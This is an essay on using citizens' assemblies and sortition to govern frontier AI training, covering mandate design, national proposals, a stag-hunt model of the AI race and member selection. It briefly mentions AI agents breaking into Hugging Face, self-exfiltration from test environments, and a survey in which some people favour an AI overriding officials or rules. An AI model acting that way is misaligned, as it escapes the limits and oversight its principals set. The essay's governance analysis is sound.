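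The Collective Intelligence Project runs international consultations called the Global Dialogues, whose published results resemble those of a survey. In its *Democracy and AI*, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives, and 28% thought an AI should go against existing rules or officials when its own calculations point to a better result. Agreement with a one-line statement is weak evidence of a settled view. Someone who agrees may be thinking of a traffic rule and might answer differently about a nuclear power station. A weekend of discussion could test whether people keep such views once they consider specific cases.

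The organisation also says that the British and American AI safety institutes, which test frontier models, were among those that used its findings to examine assumptions and shape their evaluations. If so, public opinion may have had some influence on how frontier AI is tested. But the organisation is reporting on its own success and gives no example of a test that changed.

### Narrower panels, and those of 2026

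Other panels looked at AI in one sector or one law. The Irish jury on healthcare wanted strong legislation to ensure that AI is used ethically across the health sector, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). In the United States, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* took its proposals from a Colorado statute on algorithms that make predictions or decisions about people. The statute doesn't cover generative AI or frontier models, but the poll shows how a panel can work on the text of an actual law.

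In 2026 the European Commission convened about 150 people from all 27 member states for three sessions on democratic resilience. The sessions ended in November, months after the alarm over rogue agents began. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy in call to close* lists AI among the subjects they discussed, along with social media, media literacy and crisis preparedness. Their recommendations on technology centre on reliable information and safer online spaces. The Commission promised that all 23 recommendations would inform its work, but it is too early to know whether it will act on them or give a reasoned answer.

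Organisers use the word "assembly" for different kinds of meeting. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day "stakeholder assembly" of 99 people in spring 2026, which made recommendations to the Scottish and British governments. Such a meeting can produce good advice, but it can be treated as representative of the public only if the organisers choose its members for that purpose. Ireland may yet hold a full citizens' assembly on AI, which a parliamentary committee recommended in June, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

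### Discussion usually made people more favourable to AI

Members of these panels mostly became less frightened of AI. In Belgium, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, while worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Members of the Swiss assembly also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end. In the company forums, the share of people who thought AI had positive impacts on their lives rose by 4.1 points in Brazil, 4.6 in the United States and 11.8 in Turkey (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

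The Belgian figures deserve the least weight. The panel had no control group, it opened with demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, and the organisers changed the experts to counter criticism. The 2023 forum was better designed, but it asked whether AI was good for people's own lives. That is a poor measure of concern about frontier AI, because people can like the tools they use now and still fear more advanced systems. In the Swiss survey, 62% were satisfied with the AI tools they had used and 63% feared that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, so at least a quarter of respondents must have held both views.

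Outside events can affect participants' views more than the discussion does. After discussion, 54.4% of American participants in the 2023 forum saw positive impacts from AI on their lives, compared with 47.2% in the 2025 forum. (The Stanford report calls this a drop of 9.7 points, but its own figures give 7.2.) The drop is larger than the 4.6 points that discussion had added in 2023. However, the two forums involved different people and topics, so part of the drop may not reflect a change in public mood.

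In Taiwan, the share of members who expected AI to have a positive effect on daily life rose by 9.3 points to 76.5%, and the share who expected a negative effect rose by 18.8 points to 34.9%, so some evidently came to expect both. Members' support for strict measures weakened but mostly stayed high. Support for suspending AI systems that break information standards fell by 6.9 points to 83.5%, and support for heavy fines on platforms fell by 4.4 points to 85.5%.

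Support for requiring platforms to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content changed the most, falling from about 83% to 55.6% in one afternoon. A minister relying on an ordinary poll would have greatly overestimated how firmly people wanted the rule. The ministry's published results don't explain the fall. The members may have decided that disclosure would help scammers, that it would expose trade secrets, or that nobody would read the algorithms, and each reason would call for a different law.

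## Deciding what to ask an assembly, and at what level

Organisers of the main panels so far didn't ask about training frontier models, so they got few answers about it. Anyone convening an assembly on frontier AI must decide which part of the problem suits ordinary people, how to word the question, and whether to ask it in one country or many.

### Four possible tasks

A legislature could ask an assembly to state what people value and how much risk they accept, find out what caused a technical incident, choose the response to an emergency, or judge afterwards whether institutions acted properly.

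Assemblies are best at stating values and how much risk is acceptable. Experts can estimate how long a safety rule would delay a cancer drug and how much it would reduce the chance of losing control of an AI system, but they can't determine from their expertise alone whether the delay is worth it. Experts also disagree widely about the chance of losing control, so assembly members can give conditional answers, which a legislature can use whichever estimate it later believes. For example, members might accept a six-month delay if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100 but refuse it if the chance were 1 in 100,000.

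France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which brought together 150 people in 2019 and 2020, divided the work in a similar way. The government set the target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% by 2030 compared with 1990, and asked the members how to reach it in a spirit of social justice. This left the members to discuss who should bear which burdens.

An assembly is a bad way to diagnose an incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, somebody had to read the logs, find the hole in the test environment and close it quickly. A hundred people who meet every other weekend can't do that. Members would also have to see details of the weakness, and a leak could help the next attacker.

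An assembly is also too slow to choose the response to an emergency, but its members can help beforehand. Andy Burnham had to act over the weekend after the attack on Britain's pensions department. An assembly that met a year earlier could have told him what people would accept from a prime minister in that position. For example, it could have considered whether a minister may order a company to switch off a model that hospitals rely on, for how many days, and whom the minister must inform. Officials could then act quickly within limits that people had agreed to calmly, as far as the law on emergency powers allows. Since nobody can foresee every attack, these limits should cover powers and time periods rather than particular kinds of attack.

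An assembly is well suited to reviewing an emergency once investigators have established the facts. Its members, who have no career in the company or the ministry to protect, could judge whether the company warned the authorities soon enough and whether ministers stayed within the agreed limits. Members would still be prone to hindsight bias, and they couldn't replace a court. New members would be better for a review, because people who wrote the limits may want to defend them.

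Some proposals divide the work by subject instead. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* suggests parallel juries on safety review, economic transition, rights and justice, and the "global commons", with a "meta-jury" to resolve conflicts between them. A safety jury could easily end up diagnosing incidents. It would also hear a lot about danger and little about the downsides of delay, so the meta-jury would have to make most of the difficult trade-offs.

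### Why "what should we do about AI?" fails

In December 2025, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on "Artificial Intelligence, Digitalisation and Technology". SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* gives the assembly's purpose as "inclusive public dialogue and democratic input on AI policy and ethics". The committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, said in June 2026 that the assembly would consider how Ireland should deal with the transformation AI will bring, according to his party, Fine Gael.

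The committee's work shows how big that question is. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the committee held hearings in five months of 2025, and its first interim report contained 85 recommendations. An assembly that met for four weekends, six hours a day, would have 48 hours. If it covered the same topics, it would have about 34 minutes for each recommendation, including time to learn about the subject.

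Members with so little time will probably choose the subjects they already know, or the ones the organisers explain best. The Swiss assembly, which discussed AI in general, proposed no measure against uncontrollable AI. The committee's later work was similar. *В Ирландия предлагат забрана на умните очила заради тайното заснемане*, from the Bulgarian public broadcaster BNT, describes the committee's third interim report, whose 64 recommendations include a ban on smart glasses that film people secretly. The ban may be a good idea, but it doesn't address the training of new frontier models.

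A broad question helps when a legislature doesn't yet know what worries people. Assembly members could spend one weekend choosing the two or three issues they most want parliament to address. They shouldn't also have to write policy on all of them.

### A sample mandate

Suppose a national legislature wants advice on frontier training and has the power to regulate it. Its mandate could read as follows.

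> Under what conditions, if any, may companies in this country train AI systems more capable than any that exist on the date of this mandate? Members will consider five options: (1) training continues under present law, and each company chooses its own safety tests; (2) training continues if a government-appointed evaluator has examined the company's safeguards and published the findings; (3) training continues up to set capability levels, stopping at each until a regulator gives permission; (4) training of more capable systems stops for 12 months, after which the legislature votes on whether to extend the halt; or (5) members adopt another option, or a combination, that at least a quarter of them have proposed in writing. For the option they prefer, members will state which benefits they would give up, what evidence would change their minds, and whether their answer depends on other countries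 adopting similar rules. The report will give the votes for each option and the minority's reasons. The assembly will not set technical thresholds, investigate incidents, judge individual companies or handle secret material. Copyright, chatbots for children and the location of data centres are outside its task, but members may list other concerns in an appendix. The assembly will report within 20 weeks of the legislature's vote to convene it. The legislature will answer in writing within eight weeks of the report. It will ask for new advice after 12 months, or sooner if the national testing body finds that capabilities have changed substantially.

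The words "if any" matter because they let members reject all further training or all new conditions. Belgium's organisers mistakenly took further development for granted. Asking members only how to arrange a pause would mistakenly take the pause for granted.

The question also uses a fixed date so that the conditions apply only to work beyond the current frontier. If the mandate referred instead to each company's own best model, a company that was behind would need permission to catch up with models its rivals already had. The testing body would need information from companies about their unreleased models to know where the frontier is.

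Members don't set thresholds, because a number they agree on in March could be useless by September. They can instead say that they won't accept a system that can copy itself out of a test environment, and specialists can then design tests for that ability.

Whoever writes the options has a lot of influence, as the data-centre ballots showed. The legislature could reduce this influence by publishing the draft mandate two weeks before its vote and inviting objections from an AI company and from a group that wants a ban. It should also leave out of the mandate anything it couldn't enact. The fifth option gives members some protection if the drafters still make mistakes.

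Suppose 48 of 100 members chose option 2, 44 chose option 3, and options 1 and 4 got four votes each. No option would have a majority, but the legislature would learn that 92 members wanted training to continue under outside checks. A referendum on a pause would have shown only that most people voted no.

A twenty-week schedule allows eight weeks to recruit members and prepare, ten for five weekends of meetings, and two to finish the text. Companies could release new models in that time. If the danger seemed urgent, a leader could introduce a temporary measure in the meantime, and the assembly could still advise on what should replace it.

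### Ireland's proposal and the limits of a national assembly

The Irish proposal has support from both government and opposition deputies. Ireland's parliament debated the first interim report on 26 February (Oireachtas, 2026). Malcolm Byrne, the committee's chair, asked for the assembly and a public information campaign. Niamh Smyth, the junior minister responsible for AI, said a "civic open discussion" was "a really good idea" but did not commit to an assembly.

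On 16 June, a week after the committee repeated its call, the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, answered 20 questions on the national digital and AI strategy. He had proposed a forum where government, trade unions and employers would examine AI's effects on the workplace (Oireachtas, 2026). He described it again at an AI summit in Dublin in October, according to LBC's *Government does not ‘envisage’ public sector job displacement because of AI* (2026). The forum may be useful on jobs, since its members can make agreements with each other. But it would represent organised interests, and someone who feared that people would lose control of AI would have no obvious place in it.

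The committee can't convene an assembly itself. In the Oireachtas record *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025), Martin explained that both houses establish assemblies by resolution and that the assemblies operate independently of government. Ministers can still influence the question. In an earlier Oireachtas exchange about a possible assembly on education, the government said that it would need to decide first and that several ministers would contribute to the terms of reference. If the same happened with AI, each department would have a reason to add its own subject, and the question could become even broader.

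Which ministry takes the lead also matters. In the February debate, the opposition deputy Sinéad Gibney objected to the government's plan to set up the national AI office inside the enterprise department, whose job is to attract investment. Gibney, who had led an independent state agency, thought that where an organisation was set up would always affect how it worked. The same worry applies to an assembly. In Ireland, the Taoiseach's department usually provides an assembly's administrative support, which avoids part of this problem.

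In general, a convenor should ask an assembly only about decisions that the convenor can make or has a real chance of influencing. An Irish assembly couldn't decide when a company in California trains a model, and Irish legislators can't freely replace the EU's AI Act, because it applies directly in Ireland. It would be more useful to ask what Irish ministers should argue for when EU governments discuss frontier models, or what the Irish AI office should do with its own powers. A question for the US Congress could go much further, because Congress can bind most of the leading companies.

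### Standing bodies in Britain and the United States

A standing citizens' assembly could start work on a new question without first spending eight weeks recruiting members. The 2026 University of Edinburgh report recommends that the British government set one up on AI and society, with proper resources and a continuing role in decisions. The university cites a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, in which 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input on government decisions about AI. A standing assembly could also set limits for emergencies and later review what officials did, if its members rotated in between.

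*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a standing body with more power over a narrower subject. After a three-month briefing, a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would serve for two years and select three constitutions for training AI models. AI companies, non-profits and universities could submit constitutions, and so could members of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. Some federal contracts would be open only to companies that trained their model on one of the three selected constitutions.

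No company would have to take part, but few would want to give up federal business. Frazier also expects other large customers to prefer models that meet the same standard. The council could therefore have a real effect without a law regulating every model. Members would choose between finished texts rather than write one, which makes the job manageable for people new to the subject.

The proposal relies heavily on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. The center would help compile the training material, analyse the submissions, test models trained on them and call the council back if AI capabilities changed. Experts from industry would also help write the briefing. The council would need independent advice, because companies could influence both the available constitutions and what members learned about them.

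Even a well-run council would not settle most questions about frontier AI, including whether a company should train a more capable model. And a constitution helps only if the model follows it. OpenAI didn't want its agents to break into Hugging Face, and a better statement of its wishes might not have stopped them.

### Consulting the world

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes three tiers, starting with the AI companies because they can reach people fastest. OpenAI alone passed a billion monthly users in June. In the first tier, chatbots would ask people worldwide what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution that keeps regional differences visible. In the second tier, people would discuss the draft with each other online, helped by AI facilitators.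 In the third, local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would lead to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. Landemore thinks the United Nations would be the natural body to convene it.

No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke even though many of its signatories violate it.

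She acknowledges that the people consulted in the first tier might not be representative and that the models would not be neutral. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The values in the models' answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and the answers tended to understate moral differences between societies. She responds that early constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. That is weak reassurance here, since the correction took generations and she proposes the fast first tier because time may be short.

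The companies would also have a conflict of interest, because they would ask the questions, own the models that summarised the answers and be subject to the resulting rules. A billion users are about an eighth of humanity, and people who avoid AI out of fear would be largely missing, as they were in Anthropic's interviews. The first tier is therefore a bad place to ask whether training should continue at all, but it could still be useful for collecting concerns that human assemblies then examine.

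Other organisers start from existing institutions. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, developed five templates from interviews and workshops in mid-2024. The Living Library lists them:

- Citizens review AI summits and scientific reports.
- An independent global assembly discusses AI.
- Organisers hold a series of dialogues around the world.
- People contribute through a process that uses technology to combine their knowledge.
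- Organisers of other deliberative processes add AI to their agenda.

An assembly that reviewed summits and scientific reports would have the clearest audience and deadline. Members could read an international report on AI safety and say which of its risks they found unacceptable, in time for ministers to respond at the next summit. A separate global assembly would have more freedom to choose its subject, but no authority would be due to respond to it. Adding AI to an existing process is probably cheapest. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, pointed to a global assembly that organisers were then setting up with an initial focus on climate. With this approach, members would have to divide their time between AI and other subjects.

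Connected by Data now also acts as interim secretariat for Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to include community assemblies and global deliberation in international AI governance. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Community assemblies can raise problems that a national organiser would miss, though they have no power over how AI models are trained.

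| Proposal | Convenor | Timing | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish national assembly | Both houses of parliament, after a government decision | No date agreed | Advice |
| Frazier's council | In effect, the US federal government | Two-year terms after a three-month briefing | A condition for some federal contracts |
| Landemore's three tiers | AI companies first, the United Nations last | A draft within months, then several years of discussion | Reputation and diplomatic pressure |
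| Landemore and Tang's global assembly | Independent of AI companies and national governments | Before and during a slowdown | Its credibility as a witness |
| Connected by Data's templates | Varies | One follows the calendar of AI summits | Mostly influence on other bodies |

### An assembly as witness to a slowdown

Landemore and Tang give another reason for wanting a global assembly, which is to help rivals trust each other. They describe a race between American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. Companies and officials cite the race with China as the main argument against binding rules at home.

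They compare both races to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and the stag would then escape. They would all rather have the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will go after the hare. In the AI version, the stag is slower and safer development of frontier AI, and the hare is the lead that one company or country gains by continuing to race.

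Some invented payoffs show how much trust this requires. Each number is what one country gets.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 3 |

If the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average. Racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does. Restraint is therefore better than racing only if 4*p* is greater than 3, so the country must think its rival is more than 75% likely to hold back.

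Suppose trust begins at 60%. Restraint is worth 2.4, so the country races. Technical inspections raise trust to 70% and the value of restraint to 2.8, but the country still races. If a credible assembly then raised trust to 80%, restraint would be worth 3.2 and the country would hold back. An assembly that raised trust from 30% to 50% would add 20 points, as much as the inspections and the first assembly combined, but the country would still race.

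Inspections can also help by revealing a breach early enough for the betrayed country to catch up. The payoff for lone restraint might then be 2 instead of 0, which would lower the required level of trust to 50%. Faster detection may therefore help more than a more trusted witness.

The argument fails if a country gains more by cheating. Suppose the payoff for racing against a restrained rival is 5, while the other payoffs stay the same. Racing then yields 3 + 2*p* on average, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint at every possible level of trust. Even if a perfectly reliable witness confirmed that the rival had stopped, the country would still get 5 by racing and only 4 by restraint.

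Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and solving it requires a penalty as well as assurance. Even if a player fully trusts its rival to hold back, racing yields 5 and holding back yields 4, so the expected penalty for racing must be greater than 1. If inspectors would catch half of all breaches, the penalty itself must exceed 2. In her essay on the three tiers, Landemore suggests exclusion from joint safety research and from favourable arrangements for chips and computing power. Governments and companies would have to impose these penalties, because an assembly doesn't control the supply of chips.

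Whether the real race is a stag hunt depends on what leaders believe about AI. Jay Clayton's remark about the risk of not being first sounds like fear of getting 0, which fits the stag hunt. But a leader who thinks the first superintelligence would bring lasting dominance may value winning at far more than 5. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including whoever holds it. Anyone who accepts that has good reason to prefer a shared slowdown, but persuading others would take better evidence of the danger.

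Landemore and Tang are right that evaluators can't reassure a rival government if the companies bring them in and define the thresholds they use. The most direct solution is to let both governments choose the inspectors. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites without a citizens' assembly vouching for them.

Members of an assembly can't tell what a company is training by looking at its computers. They would depend on the inspectors, so anyone who fooled the inspectors would fool the assembly too. An assembly would therefore add little to the accuracy of verification. It is better suited to stating values and reviewing conduct, so it could help decide beforehand what counts as a breach, check that inspectors got the access they were promised, and publish the inspectors' findings when governments would rather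 keep quiet.

The case for a witness is also stronger between countries than within one. Companies need not rely on trust alone, because a legislature can fine any that break a training limit, but no legislature can fine both the US and Chinese governments. Both governments would have to allow the lottery, though, and members who feared punishment at home might not say that their own government had cheated. The rival government would therefore have reason to doubt them if they reported no cheating.

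## Selecting the members

Most people ignore or decline an invitation to join a citizens' assembly, so organisers usually hold two lotteries. The first chooses more people to invite than the assembly needs, and the second chooses members from those who volunteer.

### The two-stage lottery

1. The organisers pick thousands of people or households at random and invite them.
2. People who want to take part reply and answer questions about themselves, such as their age and education. They form the pool of volunteers.
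3. The organisers set a quota for each group, usually a narrow range around its share of the population. An assembly of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.
4. A computer program draws members at random from the pool in a way that meets every quota.

Climate Assembly UK selected its 110 members from volunteers in 2020. According to Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, invitations to 30,000 households reached about 60,000 eligible people, of whom 1,715 (2.9%) volunteered. Highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people volunteered at higher rates than others.

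That response was not unusually low. In *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, Spada and Peixoto (2025) found a median acceptance rate of 4% across 343 cases in data collected by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Nine in ten cases were below 11%. The Swiss assembly on AI got volunteers from 2.5% of its letters, and the Belgian panel on AI from about 7%. These comparisons are rough because organisers count acceptance differently. For example, 55% of the people contacted for a British assembly on Brexit in 2017 were interested in principle, but 23% agreed to enter the pool.

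### A draw that is fair to the volunteers

Quotas make the volunteers' chances unequal. If graduates are overrepresented among the volunteers, each graduate has a smaller chance of a seat than someone who left school at 16. An older selection program, LEGACY, filled seats one at a time and aimed only to meet the quotas. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) tested LEGACY on data from ten real assemblies and found that in nine of them it gave some volunteers almost no chance of a seat.

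The LEXIMIN algorithm picks one panel at random from the possible panels, which are complete groups of members that meet all the quotas. It sets each panel's probability so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of a seat has as high a chance as possible. It then does the same for the next-lowest chance, and so on.

Their smallest example has five volunteers for three seats. Alice and Ciara are young women, Dan is a young man, Bob is an old man and Ella is an old woman. Only five possible panels meet the requirement of two young people and one old person, with at least one man and one woman.

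| Possible panel | Probability under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Ciara | 1/3 |
| Alice, Bob, Dan | 1/12 |
| Bob, Ciara, Dan | 1/12 |
| Alice, Dan, Ella | 1/4 |
| Ciara, Dan, Ella | 1/4 |

Each person's chance is the sum of the probabilities of the panels that include them. Ella's is 1/4 + 1/4, or 1/2, and Bob's is also 1/2. Every panel has exactly one old person, so Bob's and Ella's chances must add up to 1, and no lottery could raise the lowest chance above 1/2. The three young people share two seats and get 2/3 each. LEGACY would have given Bob 2/3 and Ella 1/3.

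The difference is much larger in practice. In one assembly with 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, the average chance of being selected was 6.4%. LEGACY left at least one volunteer with a chance of 0.03% or less, while the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was 2.6%.

De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) report in *Maximally Random Sortition* that algorithms of this type are now widely used but often choose between only a few panels, so certain volunteers may serve together almost always or never. They propose making every qualifying panel equally likely. In the small example, each panel would have a probability of 1/5, giving Dan a chance of 4/5 and Ella 2/5, which is more random but less equal. A second version of their method keeps the fairer individual chances and otherwise makes the draw as random as possible. On data from real assemblies, both versions were more likely than the LEXIMIN type to meet quotas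 that the program had not been given. That would help an assembly on frontier AI, because nobody can list in advance every trait that will matter.

Volunteers who distrust automated decisions may reasonably ask how a program chose the members. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned LEXIMIN's result into 1,000 numbered panels and drew the winning number live with lottery machines. Volunteers could look up how many of the panels included them, so someone on 47 panels knew they had a 4.7% chance of being selected. An AI assembly should also hold a live draw from numbered panels and let volunteers look up their chances.

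### How many members

The table's figures are for purely random samples of *n* members. The margin of error for an evenly split opinion is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), and the chance that no member holds a view held by 5% of people is 0.95ⁿ.

| Members | 95% margin of error | Chance that a 5% view is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 15 points | 13% |
| 150 | 8 points | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | practically zero |

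If the public were evenly split on a pause, a random group of 40 could easily begin with 14 supporters or 26. Spada and Peixoto found that the median size in the OECD's data is 40, and that only six cases had more than 800 participants.

Even these margins are too optimistic for a real assembly. They assume that everyone has the same chance of selection and that everyone selected takes part, but about 96% of people typically refuse. They also apply only before members talk to each other. After that, one persuasive member may sway the whole assembly, and a second assembly with equally typical members might reach a different result. To deal with this, Spada and Peixoto would divide one large sample between several independent assemblies and combine their results. This is easiest when every group ranks the same options, as most members would under the sample mandate above. Two or three parallel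 assemblies would cost more, but a legislature could then see how much the result depended on who took part.

An assembly is better at bringing together a range of perspectives than at measuring precisely how common each one is. A member who lost her job to a chatbot can raise a problem that the others had missed, and her point is equally good whether 3% or 8% of the public shares her experience. The value of this range is a strong reason to have more than 40 members, since a group of 150 will almost certainly include someone with a view held by one person in 20. But no assembly can include every combination of traits. Five groups each for age, income, education and region, plus two genders, produce 1,250 combinations, each of which would need its own member.

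The final report should therefore present votes as the views of the members rather than those of the public. If 48 of 100 members prefer outside evaluation and 44 prefer stopping at set capability levels, another random sample of 100 could easily reverse the order. A legislature that wants to estimate what percentage of an informed public would support a measure should instead commission a deliberative poll of about 1,000 people.

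### When worried people volunteer more often

The main danger for an assembly on frontier AI is that worry affects who volunteers. Suppose half the public is worried about AI, and 6% of worried people accept an invitation, compared with 3% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 people invited, 300 worried people and 150 others would volunteer. Two thirds of the volunteers would be worried, so a simple random draw for 90 seats would select about 60 worried members and 30 others.

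A quota of 45 seats for each side would correct the balance. Each worried volunteer would have a 15% chance of a seat, and each of the others a 30% chance. These odds are unequal among volunteers but fair to everyone who was invited, because each person had the same 0.9% chance of a seat before replying. A worried person had a 6% chance of volunteering and then a 15% chance of a seat, while the others had a 3% chance and then a 30% chance. Flanigan and colleagues apply the same idea to many traits at once in their 2020 paper. They estimate how likely each volunteer was to accept the invitation, and give volunteers from groups less likely to accept a better chance in the draw.

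Quotas for age, sex and region can't be relied on to balance a panel's level of concern about AI, because worried people may volunteer more often in every age group and region. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) used different rules to draw panels of 40 from 1,151 UK survey respondents whose level of concern about climate change was known. To match the mix of concern among all the respondents, an average of 3.8 of the 40 seats in a purely random panel would have had to go to people with a different level of concern. Quotas on seven demographic traits left the figure at 3.8, and adding political party lowered it only to 3.6. A direct quota on climate concern cut it to 1.4. AI may differ from climate change, but organisers shouldn't assume that ordinary quotas will balance opinions about it.

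The bias could also be in the opposite direction if people who fear AI feel they know too little to take part. The EPFL AI Center had asked all 734 Swiss respondents how they felt about AI, so it could have checked whether the volunteers were more or less worried than the rest. Its report compares the two groups on canton, education and politics, but not on their views of AI. It does show that opinions can affect who volunteers, since people on the right made up 11.2% of respondents but 6.8% of volunteers. Future organisers should publish the same comparison for worry about AI before they draw the members.

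### Quotas on attitude and AI use

People seem to want assembly members who share their views as well as their background. Kalayci and colleagues asked respondents which of two invented people would represent them better in an assembly. Political party mattered most for a general assembly, while party and climate concern both mattered more than any demographic trait for an assembly on climate change. One respondent wrote, "I couldn't care less about my representative's background". This supports a quota on attitude, though the respondents were judging individuals rather than a whole assembly.

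A quota for an assembly on frontier AI could use the Reuters/Ipsos question on slowing development. In an American assembly of 100, about 55 seats would go to people who thought a slowdown would be a good thing, 13 to people who thought it would be a bad thing and 32 to people who were unsure or gave no answer. The organisers would need a fresh survey that reached people who ignore invitation letters, because a quota based on the volunteers' own answers would copy their bias. They should also let each group's share vary by several seats, since opinion may shift before the first weekend.

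Some of these seats could be hard to fill. People "not at all concerned" about climate change were due 6.5 of the 110 seats on Climate Assembly UK, but only four volunteered. At that rate, the organisers would have had to reach about 105,000 people instead of 60,000 to expect seven such volunteers, and would then have had to take all seven without a lottery.

Volunteers might also lie to get a seat. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, report that a volunteer can sometimes guarantee a seat under LEXIMIN by misreporting their traits. Organisers can check someone's age but not their opinion, so a campaigner for a ban could claim to oppose any slowdown and take one of the 13 scarce seats. DemocracyNext's guide for organisers, *Before the assembly*, recommends publishing the selection method, but organisers could reduce the temptation to lie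 by waiting to publish the attitude quotas until they have collected everyone's answers. They also shouldn't tell members which quota they filled, in case members feel obliged to defend their original opinion.

Even if applicants answer honestly, a quota on attitude can't ensure that the unworried members resemble the unworried people who stayed at home. Those who volunteer may be keen technologists, while most of those who stay at home never think about AI. Adding a quota on AI use would help. In the Swiss survey, 13% of respondents had used no AI tool in the past year, so non-users would get 13 seats in an assembly of 100. People also have less reason to lie about their AI use than about their opinions. But this quota can't replace the one on attitude, because many satisfied users still fear that AI could become uncontrollable.

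Every extra quota rules out some possible panels and can make the volunteers' chances of selection less equal. The ten assemblies in the 2021 study had between four and eight quota categories. An assembly with quotas for age, sex, region, education, AI use and view on the pace of AI would have six.

### Who declines, and what might persuade them

Spada and Peixoto cite research that found six main reasons for refusing to take part. People put their private lives first, feel unable to contribute, dislike public meetings, have other commitments, feel alienated from politics or expect the assembly to change nothing. The last two matter particularly for AI because many people already distrust the institutions in charge of it. If the legislature has promised a written answer to the recommendations, the invitation should say so. It should also explain that members need no knowledge of AI.

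Assembly members can differ from the public in ways that a census doesn't record. *Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024) reports an Austrian field experiment in which participants recruited by a standard invitation differed from the public in how much they believed they controlled what happened to them. Such a difference could easily affect an assembly about losing control of AI. The researchers also tried letters that stressed people's own experiences or perspective, and organisers could run a similar test before their main mailing.

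Paying members probably helps to recruit them. Kübler and Rochat, in *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies*, describe an American experiment in which an offer of $25 made people more willing to attend a discussion. Neither the topic nor whether the discussion lasted an hour or a day made a clear difference. However, people were answering about hypothetical events, and four weekends is a much bigger commitment. In Kübler and Rochat's own survey of 2,710 Swiss voters, features that emphasised community attracted people, especially those who were usually disengaged. A fee for an AI assembly should at least replace lost wages. Childcare, paid travel and interpreters would remove obstacles that money alone may not.

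Home visits can reach people whom a bigger mailing would miss. ifok's *Overcoming hurdles to participation* describes two projects in which staff visited people who had answered neither a letter nor a reminder. The company, which runs assemblies and so has an interest in the method, says it persuaded some of them to take part and found that people often refused because of needs it could meet.

None of these measures will fully remove the bias. Spada and Peixoto point out that nobody knows whether much larger payments would attract a different unrepresentative group, and that even compulsory jury service in the United States often produces juries that are whiter, older and more educated than the population. Organisers also need reserves for each quota, because if two of an assembly's five non-users of AI drop out, replacing them with the next available volunteers could leave the group badly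 unbalanced.

### Drawing members from the whole world

A global assembly has no single register to draw members from. Some countries have no reliable list of their inhabitants, and official lists often leave out migrants, homeless people and residents of informal settlements. Organisers can instead choose places at random and invite people who live there. According to Spada and Peixoto, the organisers of one global assembly used satellite images to distribute invitations this way.

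An assembly of 100 that followed world population would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. Most countries would have none. This allocation is fair to individuals, but a government with no citizens in the assembly may see little reason to listen to it. Giving every country one seat would require almost 200 members, and a person in Iceland would have thousands of times the chance of being selected that a person in India would. A reasonable compromise is to draw members in proportion to population but guarantee each world region a minimum number of seats.

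Internet access and language would matter more in a global assembly than in a national one. Requiring members to have their own computer or speak English would exclude most of the world, so the organisers would have to lend equipment, find safe places for members to connect and pay for interpretation throughout.

Attitude quotas would be the hardest part, because the organisers would need comparable surveys about AI from every region. The word "worried" may not mean the same thing in every language, and people in some countries may not feel free to criticise their government's plans to a stranger. Until such surveys exist, the organisers could ask all volunteers the same questions about AI and publish the answers with the recommendations, but they couldn't claim that the assembly's mix of opinions matched the world's.

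## Informing the members and running the discussion

Most people selected by lottery for an assembly on frontier AI will know little about how companies train or test it. They have a few weekends to learn enough to choose between options, and whoever decides what they read and hear has a lot of influence over their choice.

### From briefing paper to draft

The sample mandate allows five weekends, which organisers could use as follows:

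1. Members write down their worries, answer the first survey and learn how companies build and test frontier models.
2. Witnesses who disagree about the danger give evidence and answer questions.
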